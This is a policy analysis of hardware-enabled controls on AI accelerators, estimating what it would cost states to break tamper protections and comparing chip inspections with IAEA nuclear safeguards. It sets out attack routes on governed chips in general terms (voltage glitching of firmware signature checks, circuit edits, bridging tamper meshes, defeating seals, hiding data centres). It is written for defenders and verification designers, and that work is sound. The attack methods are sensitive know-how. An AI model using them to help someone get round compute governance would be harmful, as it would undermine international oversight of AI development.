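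Today, the most obvious alternative to breaking a chip is to use one without controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that accelerators that predate attestation will stay in use for a substantial transition period, even if every new chip has to include governance mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would displace older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. O'Gara and colleagues add that the stock of ungoverned chips keeps growing while that work is delayed.

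Governments could close off much of this supply. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of existing chips, then recalling some to add controls. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. Nobody could prove that a government had no secret data centre, but Aarne and Petrie think the unaccounted-for compute could shrink to roughly the scale of other marginal sources, such as gaming cards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting the chips in a data centre as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of its entrances within two.

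Registries do less to stop a state from making its own chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that a country with chip factories could gradually leave an agreement by producing ungoverned chips again. For most countries that would be slow, because ASML has a monopoly on the best lithography machines and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes both as choke points. New production would also be hard to hide, because inspectors and satellites can watch factories more easily than they can look inside a sealed server.

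Each of these measures makes tampering more attractive by comparison. A government that is bad at stopping smugglers can manage with chips that are fairly weakly protected, though it also gains little from that protection. An agreement that covers nearly all chips needs the strongest protection, because a state that wants extra compute has nowhere else to get it.

### Breaks that cost almost nothing to repeat

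The threshold for m applies only if the attacker has to work on each chip. A stolen signing key or a firmware flaw would make that unnecessary. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state openly breaking a treaty might turn such a flaw into a method that works on every accelerator it owns. The per-chip cost m would then be close to zero, and the protection would hold only if finding the first flaw cost more than $30 billion, thirty times RAND's budget for a top-level operation.

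Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous version, in which the chips enforce rules that several states must agree to change. One state secretly finds a flaw that would let it quickly disable enforcement on a very large number of chips. It then refuses to sign any update, so its rivals remain bound by rules it can ignore. They think even the possibility of this might make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

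O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs by making important parts of a chip from reconfigurable circuits, so that an attacker who defeats one version can unlock only a fraction of the fleet. If finding a flaw in each version cost $1 billion, the defender in the example would need about 30 versions with no weakness in common. That would be difficult to achieve in an industry where one company designs most of the accelerators.

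Another response is to force owners to install firmware updates that fix flaws. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each operating licence could name the oldest firmware version it accepts, so a chip whose owner ignored an update would stop working when its current licence ran out. With three-month licences, an owner could delay an update for up to three months. This works against a flaw the defender knows about, but it has no effect on a chip whose licence check the attacker has already disabled.

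Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, may be more promising for small components. O'Gara and colleagues note that it can rule out some known classes of attack on simple security processors. Where the proof holds, an attacker cannot find that kind of flaw in the design, however much they spend. But the proof covers only the design, so it does not rule out attacks on the physical chip, which the owner has.

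### Physical procedures that a factory could repeat

Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. They say the cost depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes.

Ansari is more confident. He accepts that states can edit a chip's circuits, but argues that such attacks "do not scale" because working on thousands of chips individually would be economically implausible even for very capable attackers. He offers no cost estimate. At the $290,000 threshold, opening 1,000 chips would cost $290 million, which a large state could easily afford. The claim also assumes that every chip needs individual work, which an attacker would try hard to avoid.

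Engineers can sometimes turn a difficult laboratory attack into a production process. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that replaces a chip's firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature, so that it accepts the replacement. Finding the right moment may take an expert months. After that, a technician with a purpose-built rig might be able to repeat the attack on many chips, unless the designers added defences, such as having the chip check the signature several times.

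The trade in graphics cards offers a partial precedent. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer cards for AI data centres. The cards had no serious tamper protection, so this is weak evidence about governed chips, but it shows that people can dismantle and rebuild advanced processors in volume at commercial prices. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making components check one another's identities and stop working in new combinations. They also suggest embedding the parts in materials that are hard to work with, which would make industrial-scale rebuilding more expensive.

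A laboratory test on a few samples could therefore give far too high a figure for m. In many industries, the cost of each unit falls by about 20 percent every time total output doubles. If that applied here and the first chip cost $1 million to open, the hundred-thousandth would cost about $25,000, and the average across all 100,000 would be about $36,000. For the average to stay above $290,000, the first would have to cost around $8 million. Nobody knows whether tampering would follow this pattern, but a defender who ignores learning is assuming the case that favours the defence.

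The more chips an enclosure holds, the more it must cost to open. Petrie and Aarne note that a large enclosure around many chips is quicker to design and install, but an attacker who gets into it reaches all of them. At a threshold of $290,000 per chip, opening an enclosure around a rack of 72 accelerators would have to cost about $21 million.

Tamper-responsive designs, which disable the chip or erase its keys when they detect an intrusion, make an attacker's mistakes expensive. Petrie and Aarne discuss capacitors that would send a destructive voltage through the chip, and a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive powder that would burn its circuits. An attacker learning to defeat such measures would ruin many chips, but a state that destroyed 1,000 chips worth $50,000 each while practicing would add only $50 million to its fixed cost. The self-destruct mechanism is a lasting obstacle only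 if the attacker keeps triggering it after that practice.

### Making every chip need thousands of edits

Petrie's embedded off-switches are meant to prevent any cheap, repeatable procedure for breaking chips. When the chip powers on, each of its thousands of security blocks starts with a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number. The owner sends these numbers to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for each one. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if the licence is valid, adds to its allowance. Each operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, uses one unit, and the block stops working when none are left.

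An old licence is useless because the random number changes every time. The main version of the block stores no secret, so taking one chip apart does not give the attacker a key to the others. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, and Petrie proposes putting the security transistors right next to the useful ones, so that a slightly misplaced cut ruins both. The most common ion-beam tools are too coarse to edit the smallest features of current chips. An attacker who tried to fool the blocks with a voltage pulse would have to succeed in thousands of circuits, and those circuits could run their checks at random times.

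The number of blocks matters because small risks add up. If each edit has a chance q of ruining the chip, the chance that the chip survives k edits is

(1 − q)^k

Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and a state has to edit 5,000 of them to unlock it. If one edit in 10,000 destroys the chip, about 61 percent of the chips survive. If one in 1,000 does, fewer than 1 percent survive, and the state would destroy about 150 chips for each one it unlocked.

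The edits also take time. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a paper about protecting AI models by building them into a chip's wiring, puts the rent of a laboratory for taking chips apart at $5,000 to $10,000 a day. Unlocking a chip is a different task, but the figure is a rough guide to the price of a day's work at one station. If each of the 5,000 edits took ten minutes, a chip would need about 35 station-days. At the higher rate, that would cost about $350,000, which is above the $290,000 threshold. If automation cut each edit to one minute, the cost would fall to about $35,000. Whether the design is strong enough against this state therefore depends on how fast a machine can make these edits, which nobody has yet tried.

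Petrie acknowledges several limits besides theft of the licensing key. A saboteur in the design team or factory could add a way around the blocks. States may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. An attacker might also find a way to run AI workloads using only parts of the chip that no block controls, so auditors would have to check the whole layout. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and a fault in the blocks could stop legitimate users from running their chips.

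Ansari adds that 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use. He also notes that the blocks are exposed across the whole chip, with no single barrier around them. The first objection seems manageable, because blocks five times as large would still occupy only about 2.5 percent of an H100. His observation that off-switches do not yet have a working prototype is harder to dismiss. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly describes most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals rather than circuits that engineers could build.

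### How long it takes to unlock a fleet

Even a state that can afford to open every chip may not be able to do it quickly. If each chip takes d days at one station and the state has k stations, unlocking n chips takes

T = n·d / k

If each chip takes one day at a station, 200 stations take 500 days to get through the fleet of 100,000. The table varies the time per chip and the number of stations, assuming that the stations run continuously and no chips are lost.

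| Work per chip | 200 stations | 1,000 stations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 station-days | 50 days | 10 days |
| 1 station-day | 500 days | 100 days |
| 3.5 station-days | 4.8 years | 350 days |
| 35 station-days | 48 years | 9.6 years |

A state could buy more stations, but it would probably find staffing them harder. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that the equipment for one laboratory costs $500,000 to $2 million, so equipping 1,000 stations would cost at most $2 billion. Keeping one station staffed day and night takes about five workers, so 200 stations would need about 1,000 operators and 1,000 stations about 5,000. A workforce of 1,000 is already as large as RAND's top-level operation. A state that no longer cared about secrecy might employ 5,000, but it would still have to find specialised machines in quantities that suppliers would notice. O'Gara and colleagues warn that ion-beam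 tools and electron microscopes are getting cheaper, so the equipment constraint may weaken.

The state does not have to wait for the whole fleet either. With 200 stations and one station-day per chip, it would have 20,000 working chips after 100 days. If that is enough for an important training run, the run could start then instead of after 500 days. A firmware exploit could unlock the whole fleet in about the time it takes to install an update, regardless of the number of stations.

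### The effect of ageing

Delay also makes a chip less valuable to the attacker, as the lower rents of older chips show. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch, a range with a midpoint of about 1,200 days.

Suppose the state receives its chips at launch, spends 500 days developing the break and then unlocks the chips at a steady rate over the next 500. The average chip becomes available on day 750 and has 450 useful days left, or 37.5 percent of its life. If the $30 billion of strategic value is spread evenly over that life, the state can expect to get only about $11 billion, and the required marginal cost falls from $290,000 to about $100,000.

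Because the chips age, time also limits how many the state can unlock, regardless of price. After 500 days of development, the state has 700 days left, in which 1,000 stations can do 700,000 station-days of work, or seven for each of the 100,000 chips. If a protection took more than seven station-days per chip to defeat, part of the fleet would stay locked until it was obsolete, even though the work would cost only about $70,000 per chip at $10,000 a day. For a large fleet, the defender may therefore find it easier to make tampering slow than unaffordable.

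O'Gara and colleagues see a further advantage in short chip lifetimes. If each new generation repairs the weaknesses of the last, attackers have to start again every two or three years. This assumes the maker knows about the weaknesses, but a state would try to keep the ones it found secret. Attackers also carry experience from one generation to the next, so the second break would probably cost less than the first.

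The benefit of ageing depends on continued growth in computing power. Petrie and Aarne note that older accelerators would stay useful for longer if that growth slowed. An international agreement to limit AI development might slow it. If the chips were then useful for ten years, the average chip in the example would still have about 80 percent of its life left when the state unlocked it, so the state would lose little by waiting.

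### When a finite cost is enough

Cost alone may be enough to stop a state with moderate ambitions. If the state values the fleet's compute at $3 billion, m has to exceed only $20,000, which is two to four days' work at the rents above. A design that really required thousands of careful edits would probably push m above that. Cost also has a reasonable chance of stopping a state that has a cheaper source of compute, or one that needs so many chips that it could not unlock them before they became obsolete.

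All of these cases depend on the state having no cheaper way in through the keys, firmware or production process. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that better hardware protection may lead attackers to use cyberattacks instead, and that new hardware can introduce new weaknesses. The defender also needs evidence about m from skilled teams trying to open chips in large numbers, since a single success in a laboratory shows only that the attack is possible.

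Such protection will not be ready soon. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states. Ansari gives the same range for developing on-chip mechanisms, and estimates that it would take about four more years for enough chips to have them. For most of the next decade, a state's easiest option may be to use chips with weak controls or none.

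No cost that a designer can demonstrate is likely to be enough to deter a state that sees compute as vital and has no good alternative. The state might value the compute at $30 billion or $300 billion, and the designer cannot find out which. If the state needs only a few thousand chips, the time needed to break each one and the number of stations will not delay it for long. If it finds a flaw in the firmware, breaking each additional chip costs nothing. A designer can still ensure that the break takes longer and involves more people, which gives other governments a better chance of discovering it before the state has finished using the chips.

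## What nuclear safeguards aim to detect, and how fast

How soon other governments must discover a break depends on how quickly the state can benefit from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has planned its inspections around the same question since the early 1970s. Its inspectors deal with governments that own the material, control the site and may be lying, and inspectors of governed chips could face the same situation.

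### What the agency's agreements require

IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the template for most of the agency's safeguards agreements. It sets the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. If a state diverts plutonium, inspectors have to notice soon enough for other governments to act, but they do not have to stop the diversion themselves. For deterrence to work, the state has to expect that inspectors will notice in time.

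The template also keeps the burden of proof low. It covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and the IAEA has explained in its *Bulletin* that this wording means inspectors don't have to show what a state did with the missing material. The agency's board can also act when inspectors cannot verify that nothing has gone missing. A chip agreement could copy both rules. If inspectors found 5,000 chips opened or missing, they would not have to prove what the chips had computed, which the owner could easily hide.

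### Quantities, times and probabilities

The agency turns this objective into numbers. The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The figure allows for processing losses, so it differs from a critical mass. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. A timeliness goal is the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its detection. The goals in the table come from the glossary's 2001 edition.

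| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

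The conversion times assume that the state has already built the plants it needs, practised with substitute materials and finished every other part of the bomb. They don't include the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

To meet the detection goals, inspectors have to check separated plutonium about once a month, used fuel about every three months and low-enriched uranium about once a year. The agency can accept longer intervals in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

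These intervals are not always short enough. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, three weeks before the inspectors contacted it. The one-year goal looks even weaker for a large enrichment plant. In one idealised calculation, a plant that normally fuels about 30 large reactors and has a month's output in stock could make 80 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium in nine days. The agency partly compensates by visiting the centrifuge halls of such plants at short notice.

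Inspectors cannot measure everything, so the agency sets a target probability that each check will find a diversion, usually 20, 50 or 90 percent. This probability combines the chance of selecting a suspicious item with the chance of recognising that something is wrong with it.

The agreements also cap the amount of inspection. For plants that handle plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √L person-days, where L is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, and the cap never falls below 450. A plant with 900 kg can receive up to 900 person-days a year, and a plant with 3,600 kg can receive up to 1,800. Larger stocks therefore get less inspection per kilogram. Random sampling reduces this problem, because the number of items inspectors need to check depends mainly on what share of them a cheat has tampered with.

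### A significant quantity of compute

The closest equivalent for chips is the computation needed to train one frontier model. A useful figure is 5×10²⁶ operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. An H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. If C is the size of the run, n the number of chips and r the useful speed of each, the run takes

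T = C / (n·r)

With 100,000 chips, that is 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. The same computation would take 10,000 chips about four years.

The right value of C is open to argument. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. Fourfold growth from Grok 4 would give a run of about 2×10²⁷ operations in 2026, which 100,000 H100s would need 19 months to complete. But an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models might set its limit well below the largest run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four would forbid training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

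| Size of the run (operations) | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 5×10²⁶ | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

At the lowest limit, a state with 100,000 unlocked chips could break the rule in less than a day, and no schedule of visits would catch the violation in time. The agency inspects large stores of plutonium continuously, following every important operation. A strict chip agreement would need similar monitoring, either by people at the site or by devices that the owner cannot switch off unnoticed.

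Some violations need very little compute. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model from a protected system may require only one compromised device, so the significant quantity for that threat would be a single chip.

Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material. The agency distinguishes items, such as numbered fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powder. Measurements of powder always contain errors, so inspectors at a bulk plant have to decide whether a small shortfall is an error or a theft. Chips can be individually identified, like fuel assemblies, so a missing chip wouldn't be mistaken for a measurement error.

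A state could still report working chips as broken. If it owned five million chips and reported 3 percent of them broken each year, it could remove 150,000 a year, more than enough for the 145-day run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site.

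### Conversion time for a locked chip

For governed chips, conversion time is the time needed to unlock the chips by tampering and complete the training run. The 500 days of research in the earlier example do not count, because the agency assumes that a state has prepared everything in advance.

The run needs about 14.5 million chip-days. A firmware exploit could unlock the whole fleet almost at once, so conversion would take about 145 days. Physical tampering takes longer. If each station takes one day to unlock a chip, and chips can join the run as they become available, a state with 1,000 stations could finish on about day 195, and a state with 200 stations on about day 380.

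Suppose a state uses the firmware exploit just after an inspection. Inspectors who return every 30 days make four more visits before the run ends, while those who return every 90 days make one. The table shows the chance that at least one of those visits exposes the violation, using the agency's three levels and assuming each visit is an independent test.

| Chance of detection per visit | Every 90 days | Every 30 days |
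|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.99% |

Four mediocre inspections protect better than one good one. They can also give earlier warning, because the state has completed only about a fifth of the run by day 30 but more than three-fifths by day 90. Other governments need some of the time left in the run to confirm the finding and decide how to respond.

### How many chips to inspect

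The chance of detection on each visit depends on how many chips the inspectors examine. Let f be the share of the fleet that the state has tampered with, and q the chance that an inspection recognises a tampered chip. A randomly chosen chip then exposes the violation with probability q·f, and fails to with probability 1 − q·f. If inspectors examine s chips, the chance that all of them fail to expose it is (1 − q·f)^s. The chance of detection is therefore

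P = 1 − (1 − q·f)^s

The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the fleet. Suppose the state has tampered with 10 percent of its chips. If inspectors always recognise tampering, they need to sample 29 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If they recognise it only half the time, they need 59. The table gives the sample size needed for the same chance in other cases.

| Share of chips tampered with | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
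|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

Fleet size does not appear in the formula. A sample of 59 works as well for a million chips as for 10,000, as long as the tampered share is the same. But a state with a larger fleet can get the chips it needs by tampering with a smaller share. A state that needs 100,000 chips and owns 200,000 has to tamper with half of them. If it owns five million, it has to tamper with only 2 percent, and inspectors who always recognise tampering must sample 149 chips instead of five.

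Slow tampering also gives inspectors more chances to detect it. With 200 stations, the state in the example would have opened 6,000 of its 100,000 chips after a month. A sample of 59 would have an 83 percent chance of exposing this even if q were only 0.5, and the state would still be about 350 days away from finishing its run.

A good firmware exploit could defeat the whole method. If it left no physical trace and produced normal attestations, q would be zero for an inspector looking for cuts and broken seals. P would then also be zero, no matter how many chips the inspector examined or how many times they visited. For physical attacks, q depends on how reliably seals and enclosures record an intrusion.

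Inspectors must also avoid accusing honest states. If an inspection wrongly flags 1 percent of untouched chips, a sample of 59 untouched chips would produce at least one false alarm about 45 percent of the time. The current glossary gives 1 percent as a typical false-alarm probability for the agency's statistical tests. Keeping the risk that low for the whole sample would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 5,900 for each chip. Inspectors would probably use a quick check first and send suspicious chips to a laboratory, which takes time but makes a false accusation much less likely.

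The formula works only if the inspectors choose the chips, because a state that knew the sample in advance could present untouched ones. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plutonium plants, but it may carry out some without notice. It also inspects several sites at the same time so that a state cannot borrow material from one to fill a gap at another. Chip inspectors would need a registry to choose from and a way to check that each chip they were shown was the one they had selected. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when they are switched off, since an owner would normally have to power down a chip to open it. They also suggest using cameras to monitor installed clusters between visits.

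### The one-in-a-thousand check

For the random sample of finished devices mentioned earlier, Aarne and Petrie suggest a rate of about one in a thousand. Laboratories would check the behaviour of each selected device, trigger its self-disabling mechanism and, for some of them, compare detailed images of the chip with the approved design. Here the sampling rate is fixed, so the chance of catching an attacker who slips n compromised devices into production is

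P = 1 − (1 − q/1000)^n

If the tests always recognise a compromised device, the chance of discovery is less than 10 percent for a batch of 100, 63 percent for a batch of 1,000 and about 95 percent for a batch of 3,000. If the tests recognise a compromised device only half the time (q = 0.5), the chance for a batch of 1,000 falls to 39 percent.

The check works best together with random delivery, which forced the state in the earlier example to rig about 200,000 devices to receive 10,000 rigged ones. Even if the tests detected only one rigged device in a hundred, they would expose the scheme about 86 percent of the time. But this protects only against tampering during production.

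### What inspectors missed

Every calculation so far assumes that inspectors know where the chips are. Nuclear inspectors made a similar assumption until 1991, when it proved wrong.

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had no routine right to enter. In 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors had found no diversion at the places they covered, but most of the weapons programme was elsewhere.

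In its first declaration to the agency, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. American satellite pictures showed two sites where it might have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

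Safeguards had until then focused mainly on material and activities that states had declared, as the IAEA acknowledged in an account of the reforms that followed. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which binds only the states that accept it. Those states give the agency more information and let inspectors visit more places, generally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'. The agency can then judge whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

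Iran shows how long concealment can last. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* entered into force in May 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz, and the agency later found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed another enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2016 but stopped in 2021.

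On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, more than ten significant quantities. In November it reported that it had been unable to verify this stock for five months, whereas the timeliness goal for such material is one month.

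Outsiders learned of the hidden Iraqi and Iranian sites through a war, an opposition group and foreign intelligence. In North Korea alone, routine safeguards work at a declared site provided the first strong evidence. These cases include only discovered programmes, so the true detection record of safeguards may be worse.

### Finding a hidden data centre

For AI, a hidden site would most likely contain ungoverned chips or chips that had disappeared from the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many there could be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If each of those chips were as fast as an H100, together they could complete the 5×10²⁶-operation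 run in two weeks.

A large number of AI chips would be hard to hide in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. At that size, a data centre usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. An automated classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones.

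The limit in chips may be somewhat lower. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, including networking and other equipment, so 10 megawatts would support fewer than 7,000. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

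All of this applies to owners who are not trying to hide. A determined state could generate its own electricity, disguise the building as a factory or put the chips underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not then rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 chips could complete the example run in 145 days.

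Teague and colleagues also examined the seabed as a hiding place. Power and cooling would be manageable there, but repairs would not. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and technicians could not reach a sealed capsule to replace a faulty cable. Construction would also attract attention, because only about 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

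*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could also divide a large run among several sites with about 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would supply the 100,000 chips in the example, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

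*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden compute as a separate task from checking declared sites. It would add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, but says whistleblowers' value depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise lists 28 ways to verify compliance, with a separate group for covert projects. The nuclear record supports this emphasis on human sources. It also suggests that finding a hidden site can take years, while building the model may take only months.

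### Where chips differ from plutonium

Chip inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors, because a chip stockpile missed in the first census gradually loses much of its value as the chips age, while plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years.

But the amount of compute needed for a given capability also falls as training methods improve. The significant quantity of plutonium stays roughly constant because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, whereas a compute limit would have to be lowered repeatedly. If the requirement fell threefold each year, then after three years a state could match the model from the 5×10²⁶-operation run with about 1.9×10²⁵ operations. A site with 10,000 H100s, near the edge of what satellites can reliably detect, would then need 54 days instead of four years. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help those with more compute to stay ahead,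 so it may be enough to control the most powerful models of the day. That works if the danger comes from falling behind a rival, but less well if a model of a certain ability is dangerous in anyone's hands.

Compute also leaves no isotopic trace. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. After a training run, by contrast, the owner can erase the data, and a chip that trained a forbidden model then looks much like one that ran weather forecasts. AI inspectors therefore have to catch the run while it is happening, find signs of tampering, or obtain evidence from people and records.

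A chip agreement would also face different politics, because it would have to apply fully to the United States and China, which lead the world in AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the three other recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for them covered only selected facilities. The agency has never had to establish that either the United States or China has no secret nuclear sites.

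The most important difference is that software can be copied. Diverted plutonium is missing from somewhere, and inspectors can sometimes recover it years later, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. If inspectors discover an illegal training run a week after it ends, they can seize every chip involved and still leave copies of the model in other buildings or countries. Even an interrupted run may produce a usable, if weaker, model. A timeliness goal for chips therefore has to be considerably shorter than the conversion time.

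## Tamper evidence and proof of who broke the chip

Inspectors can catch a cheat only if tampering leaves a trace they can recognise, however many chips they examine. Leaving no trace may be much harder for a state than paying for the break. An attacker who only wants compute can accept losing, say, a tenth of the chips because the rest still run, but one who also wants secrecy has to restore nearly every chip well enough to pass inspection. If a state restores 99 percent of 100,000 chips perfectly, 1,000 still carry a mark, and a random sample of 299 chips has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

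Traces of tampering also put more of the chips' value to a state at risk than added costs do. If opening each chip costs $10,000 more, a state prepared to spend $30 billion loses $1 billion. If inspectors find a trace early enough, the state could lose the whole $30 billion, because other governments may respond while it is still using the chips.

### A different standard for states

Ansari therefore sets different standards for different attackers. Companies would mostly attack through software, for example by altering weakly protected firmware or disguising a training run as other work. Well-funded non-state groups could also disturb a chip's voltage or read secrets from its power use, though only on selected chips. Bypassing the controls should cost both groups more than obeying them. Ansari asks only that attacks by states, which can edit a chip's circuits, be "sufficiently detectable"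 through inspections, cross-sections of sampled chips or discrepancies in a registry. He takes this approach from nuclear safeguards.

Detecting tampering is a more realistic aim than building a chip no state can open, but it doesn't cover backdoors added during design or manufacture, which would leave the chip's seals intact. Ansari considers these backdoors the more serious threat from states. He doesn't say how likely detection has to be. A 5 percent chance and a 95 percent chance would affect a government's decision very differently, and the chance depends on how the chip records tampering.

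### Seals

A seal is the simplest such record and, unlike a lock, does not have to keep anyone out. On a server, it might be a numbered strip across the lid that an inspector photographs when it is applied and checks against the photograph at the next visit. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005) defines defeating a seal as removing it and resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. His team at Los Alamos National Laboratory identified at least 105 types of attack. Some do not target the seal itself, such as bribing someone at the factory for a duplicate or altering the inspector's records.

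Most seals protect an owner's property from thieves, but under a treaty the owner is the suspect and is alone with the seals most of the time. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, add that inspectors may only be allowed to watch while the facility's own staff fit the seals. A dexterous employee can leave a seal slightly open, or palm it and fit a different one. Such cheating is riskier for the host if inspectors take used seals away to examine them.

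### Conductive meshes

A conductive mesh is a fine wire that winds back and forth through the wall of an enclosure. A circuit inside continuously measures the wire's resistance or capacitance, and cutting or drilling through the wall changes the reading. The circuit can then store an alarm or erase the chip's keys. Inspectors can check for an alarm remotely if the chip includes it in its attestations. The circuit needs a battery so that it keeps working if an attacker unplugs the server, but a flat battery looks much like an attack.

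Attackers may try to bridge the wires before cutting them so that the reading stays the same, or they may avoid the mesh. Petrie and Aarne note that a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure somewhere. They suggest filling air openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure.

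It is difficult to say how often a mesh would catch a skilled attacker. *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, found few measurements of how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and no comprehensive study of how much readings vary without an attack. Each research group chooses its own test cases and mostly reports which ones its sensors detected. Harrison and colleagues recommend relying first on cryptographic checks between components, which work however small the attacker's probe is, and using tamper sensors for attacks those checks miss.

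### Enclosures that generate a key

The enclosure described earlier generates a key from tiny manufacturing variations in its mesh. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function because nobody can reproduce the variations exactly. If the chip signs its attestations with that key, the enclosure can reveal tampering without a battery or a stored alarm. An inspector sends the chip a random number and checks the signature that comes back, and the chip cannot produce a valid signature if the enclosure has been damaged.

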